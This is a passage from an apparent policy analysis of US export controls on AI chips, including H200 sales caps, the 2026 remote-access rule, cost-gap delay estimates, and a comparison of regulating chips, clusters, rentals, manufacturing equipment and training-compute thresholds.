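- The chips sent to China and Macau may add up to at most half the TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
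- Military users may not have the chips or rent time on them.

The presumption of refusal remains for chips that a company ships to China from a third country, even if they are below both ceilings.

The limit on quantity matters because a buyer can make up for slower chips with more of them. IFP estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more. H200s offered about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as B300s. IFP also estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited sales of H200s could cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

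But a cap of half is generous for a popular product. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of 7.9 billion.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

All these rules applied to sending chips abroad, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed this view in 2014.

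A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

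In H100s, the threshold is:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 / 15,824 = about 758 H100s

At 40% utilization, 758 H100s deliver 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In 100 days they could complete 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the estimated training compute of Llama 3 70B. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them more than ten years. The threshold is far below what a frontier developer needs, but without a licence a Chinese company could still get enough chips to fine-tune models or serve a fairly large number of users.

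With newer chips, the same TPP buys less training at 16 bits:

| | Chips needed for 12,000,000 TPP | Combined 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2,500 TB/s |
| B300 | 222 | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1,800 TB/s |
| Rubin | 86 | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1,600 TB/s |

This happens because a chip's TPP is based on the number format in which it scores highest, which for the newest chips is 4 or 8 bits. A customer who can use only 16-bit numbers gets less than half as much computing performance from 86 Rubins, which fill little more than one rack, as from 758 H100s.

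The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as one unit. A customer could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected buildings and stay below the threshold in each. Using the buildings together for one training run, with a method such as DiLoCo, might make them count as linked. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how data centres are added together to be key issues in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

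The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, a further transfer of the chips can require a licence, whoever holds them by then. Data centres that already provided this much computing power before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Because BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on, the rule also adds licence requirements for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

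The new control covers only chips in the two categories from 2023 and computers that contain them, so H20s and gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 seem to fall outside it. A data centre could rent a Chinese company 5,100 H20s, which together exceed 12,000,000 TPP and have about eight times the memory bandwidth of 758 H100s.

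## Which hardware should policy target?

A hardware rule can delay a training run but not prevent it forever, because reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. Rules that cover large clusters of any kind of chip delay frontier training most dependably, because other chips can substitute for data-centre AI chips. Hardware rules delay the running of finished models only briefly, whatever chips they cover.

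### How long does a cost gap delay a developer?

Suppose a training run costs $100 million on AI chips. A developer has $100 million but can get only substitutes that cost ten times as much for the same work, so it would need $1 billion. If the cost of reaching the same ability falls fourfold each year, the price drops to $250 million after one year and $63 million after two. The developer can afford the run after about 1.7 years. In general:

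delay in years = ln g / ln r

Here g is the cost of the substitutes relative to AI chips, r is the factor by which the cost of a fixed ability falls each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the number of times we have to divide g by r to reach 1.

The table applies it to several gaps from the earlier comparisons between AI chips and CPUs:

| Cost gap (g) | Delay if r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 10 | r = 50 |
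|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Xeons with matrix units, 40% utilization) | 1 year | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 (the same Xeons, 16% utilization) | 2 years | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 (bottom of Khan's range) | 3.3 years | 1.7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 28 (Xeons at 32 bits, no matrix units) | 4.8 years | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 (top of Khan's range) | 10 years | 5 | 3 | 1.8 |

This model is illustrative, not a forecast, but it shows that increasing the gap a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, only triples the delay. The value of r therefore matters as much as the long-debated question of whether AI chips are tens or thousands of times better.

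### How fast does the cost of an ability fall?

Costs fall because hardware gets cheaper and developers find better algorithms and training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gain at 1.3 times from hardware and 3 times from algorithms. Together, these cut costs by a factor of about 4 a year (r ≈ 4).

Actual prices have fallen at a similar rate. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to a standard accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold per year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold per year.

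More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. A developer restricted to CPUs doesn't get that gain, only whatever improvement CPUs make. Estimates for algorithms and data vary far more:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in training compute for a fixed ability |
|---|---|
| 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, first stage of training only | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
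| Many benchmarks combined into one scale | 6 times |
| The same scale, only models with the best algorithms | 9 times (3 to 40) |
| Best guess for all training, including later stages | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| Most efficient models from 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The first row is converted from a halving time of 8.4 months, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The next two come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Ho now guesses 10 times, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and warns that the number might change from day to day. Developers seldom publish how much computation they used, and models can do well on a benchmark without being equally good at real work.

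The last row comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and fast progress strengthens its case for acting soon. But the paper's method suits this question because it tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach each level of ability, which is what matters to a developer trying to catch up. MIRI forecast 20-fold progress for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

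A developer cut off from AI chips may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 may come from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help large training runs more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The estimate for frontier models is extrapolated from these tiny runs, so it is weak evidence about the exact size of the effect.

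Know-how is also unevenly spread. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability. But a developer that is behind can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT's abilities with 3% of the computation. Chip controls do not prevent distillation, but it saves computation only if someone else has already trained the stronger model.

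### Budgets, time and a moving frontier

The formula assumes that the developer has exactly enough money to train the model on AI chips. In the example above, a government with $1 billion would not have to wait. A company with $10 million would have to wait 1.7 years even with AI chips, and 3.3 years without them.

It also treats money as the only limit. In the earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days, a developer using Xeons would need 110,000 of them, 83 megawatts of power and a network to connect them. Obtaining any of these could delay the project longer than raising the money for the chips.

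The leaders will have better models by the time the developer reaches its goal. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, and training cost has grown 3.5-fold per year.

Pilz and colleagues explain this with two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of AI ability. The performance effect is that everyone can get more ability for the same money. This includes the companies that spend the most, so they can stay ahead while older abilities spread.

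We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose algorithms improve threefold per year and hardware 1.3-fold, while the leaders' training compute grows fivefold. Counting better algorithms as extra computation, the leaders gain a factor of 15 each year. A developer that starts level with them but never raises its budget gains a factor of 3.9:

| After five years | Growth in effective computation | Matches the frontier of |
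|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 760,000 times | year 5 |
| Constant budget, AI chips | 900 times | year 2.5 |
| Constant budget, substitutes at ten times the cost | 90 times | year 1.7 |

The constant budget puts the developer 2.5 years behind, and lacking AI chips adds about ten months. Small developers would therefore fall behind even without controls. Controls matter most for a rival that could otherwise match the leaders' spending.

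A developer behind the frontier can still be dangerous, however. If helping someone make a biological weapon takes a certain level of ability, any model that reaches that level can help, even after the frontier has moved on. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to be the first to encounter most dangerous abilities, which gives governments time to prepare before others catch up. They suggest using the leaders' better models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do. But they warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for something a weaker model helped to design.

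### Which routes would each rule cover?

The developer in the 10²⁶ FLOP example could buy or rent B300s, or buy gaming cards or Xeons instead. A large country could also make its own chips. The table shows which routes different rules would cover:

| Target of the rule | Buy B300s | Rent B300s | Buy gaming cards | Buy Xeons | Make AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of data-centre AI chips | yes | no | no | no | no |
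| Sales of gaming cards as well | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Large clusters of any chip | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Remote access | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Memory and chip-making equipment | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Training compute above a threshold | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A "yes" means that the rule covers the route, whether or not officials would notice someone using it. Rules on clusters and training compute look best in the table but are the hardest to enforce abroad, because enforcement requires the cooperation of the country where the computers are.

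### Data-centre AI chips and gaming cards

Sales of data-centre AI chips are the easiest place to start. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind. A rule limited to them would affect almost no computer users.

But the cost gap doesn't justify ignoring other hardware. In the example, the gaming cards cost about the same as the B300s, so the formula gives no delay. Sastry and colleagues accept that training on many linked gaming cards is possible in principle, and that the loss of performance might not stop a determined developer. For now, the cards' small memory, slow links and short supply are bigger obstacles than their price. Nvidia could improve the memory and links in its next gaming cards, so regulators should review the exemption at least once a year, as Sastry and colleagues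 recommend for such thresholds.

Controlling every gaming card would be a poor solution, because requiring a licence for each buyer would burden millions of people to catch the few who fill warehouses with cards. Sellers could instead report large orders, though a determined buyer could split an order among many shops. It is harder for the buyer to split up the warehouse itself, which is the main argument for regulating clusters.

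### Large clusters of any chip

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty of this kind for MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors training above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a task together.

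Scher and colleagues see no "bright line" between AI chips and other chips, so they count total processing performance (TPP), the measure in American export rules. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,184. This is how many of each chip it takes to exceed that:

| | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 17 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 5 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 38 |
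| Intel Xeon 6980P at 3.2 GHz | about 6,700 | 38 |
| AMD EPYC 9965, no matrix units | about 900 | about 280 |

The treaty would not affect someone with a few gaming computers, but it could affect most ordinary data centres. It covers chips that an owner could configure to train or run AI, which includes any CPU. Two of the 192-CPU racks that AMD has modelled would exceed the limit, even if they were running a bank's accounts. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex.

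Exempting all CPUs without matrix units would solve this problem, but it would also exempt a cluster of about 5,200 EPYCs, which could reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. A higher limit for such CPUs would be a better compromise.

Officials would also struggle to find clusters this small. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

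The limit would become outdated quickly too. Sixteen H100s need about a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. If algorithms improve threefold per year, a single RTX 5090 will be as useful for training in 3.3 years as 16 H100s are now, or in 1.6 years if they improve tenfold per year. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a similar proposal by Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower its limits on computation as algorithms improve. But the limit would eventually cover household computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor these and consider it wrong to try.

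They therefore also want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This ban is the most intrusive part of the treaty. It follows from the delay calculation, because no fixed limit on hardware lasts if r stays well above 1.

A government that wants to watch frontier training, rather than stop all progress, can set a much higher limit. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilization. A limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover that run whether it used B300s, gaming cards, Xeons or EPYCs, and intelligence services could probably find clusters of this size. Reaching the limit would take about 177,000 EPYCs, so it would affect few ordinary businesses. A developer could still stay under the limit by splitting the run among several smaller sites with a method such as DiLoCo, so the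 rule should count the combined hardware of all sites working on the same model.

### Rented computing power

Controls on sales achieve little if the same customer can rent the chips. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of Congress proposed a law in June 2026 that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The department's November rule goes further by requiring licences for some large rentals. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

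Renting also has an advantage for regulators. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter can't take back a chip it has sold. Sastry and colleagues suggest making access to large amounts of computing power conditional, for example on an audit of the customer's model. A government might therefore prefer that a foreign company rent chips in a friendly country rather than buy its own.

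Cloud use is hard to monitor because cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' work, and customers can hide their identity behind shell companies. But a cloud company already knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how they are connected. That is enough to recognize a frontier training run without reading the data, but not to recognize someone adapting an existing model on a few servers.

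### Memory and manufacturing equipment

Controls on chip-making equipment work regardless of the size of the efficiency gap between AI chips and CPUs, and they involve far fewer companies than controls on finished chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers it much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find chips already sold.

The limit is then quantity rather than price, so the formula can use the ratio of available computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to have 26 times as much computing power as Huawei's. That ratio corresponds to a delay of three years if algorithms improve threefold per year, or 1.4 years if they improve tenfold.

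Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are narrower but work faster, because the supply of HBM currently limits Huawei's production more than factory capacity does. They don't affect gaming cards or most CPUs, which use other memory, or chips like Taalas's HC1 that store the model in their own circuits. Neither kind of control affects hardware a country already has, such as China's LineShine supercomputer.

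Critics argue that controls speed up China's chip industry by guaranteeing it customers. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting off chips gives China more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, and that the United States would have less influence over Chinese AI if China succeeded. China's ban on H20 imports supports the critics, since it suggests that the government wants domestic chips even when American ones are available. But it also suggests that the effort to build them would continue if the controls ended.

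The argument is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on equipment. Selling chips to China takes customers from Huawei, while withholding equipment limits how many chips Huawei can make. Khan's 2019 proposal combined tight controls on equipment with continued sales of chips. IFP's estimates for unlimited H200 sales suggest that this approach would make the American lead much smaller in the near term. A government that expects very dangerous models within a few years should give more weight to this immediate loss than to China's chip industry in the 2030s.

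### Training-compute thresholds

Some rules apply according to how much computation was used to train a model, regardless of the hardware. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes such thresholds as a trigger for identifying which models deserve closer scrutiny.

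A developer can't escape a rule based on the amount of compute used by switching chips. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization takes about 1,300 B300s or 11,000 Xeons, and the developer has the same duties either way. A regulator can therefore apply the rule without knowing the efficiency gap or defining an AI chip.

But computation is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that training a model to reason can add more ability per operation than other training after the first stage. A simple count of training computation may miss the computation used in distillation, and giving a model tools such as web search after training can also make it more capable.

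As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold would also come to miss models as capable as those it covers now. An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years if algorithms improve threefold per year, and 10²² if they improve tenfold. This problem matters less if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, which keep using more computation.

A threshold relies on companies to report their training honestly. Secret projects won't report theirs, so a threshold works best together with a rule on large clusters, which helps regulators find the computers these projects use.

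### Frontier training and running finished models

The same cost gap hinders large projects far more than small ones. A tenfold gap raises the cost of a $1,000 training run to $10,000, which a small company can easily afford, but it raises the cost of a $1 billion run to $10 billion, which would stop nearly everyone. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds a similar split in past progress. Frontier advances came mostly from using more computation, while the computation needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

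Some dangerous models may never need much hardware. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. One Xeon could do that in 11 days at 40% utilization. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. No practical rule on chips would cover either project.

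According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold per year, partly because of competition between providers. At those rates, falling prices offset a tenfold efficiency gap between chips in 12 to 17 months. For a single user, the B300's lead over the Xeon in memory bandwidth per dollar is only about twofold, which falling prices offset in four or five months.

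Chip controls are therefore easy to evade for someone who wants to run one copy of a model, as critics argue, but harder to evade for anyone who needs millions of copies. CPUs gain little from batching, so a company serving the public or an attacker running thousands of agents at once still needs many AI chips.

AI systems that do AI research are the most important case of large-scale use. Barnett warns that such systems could improve algorithms rapidly without any new frontier training. That would raise r and shrink every delay in the first table. If r rose from 4 to 50, even a thousandfold gap would delay a developer by less than two years. Clusters that only run models would then matter as much as those that train them, and a rule based on the number of chips in a cluster would cover both.
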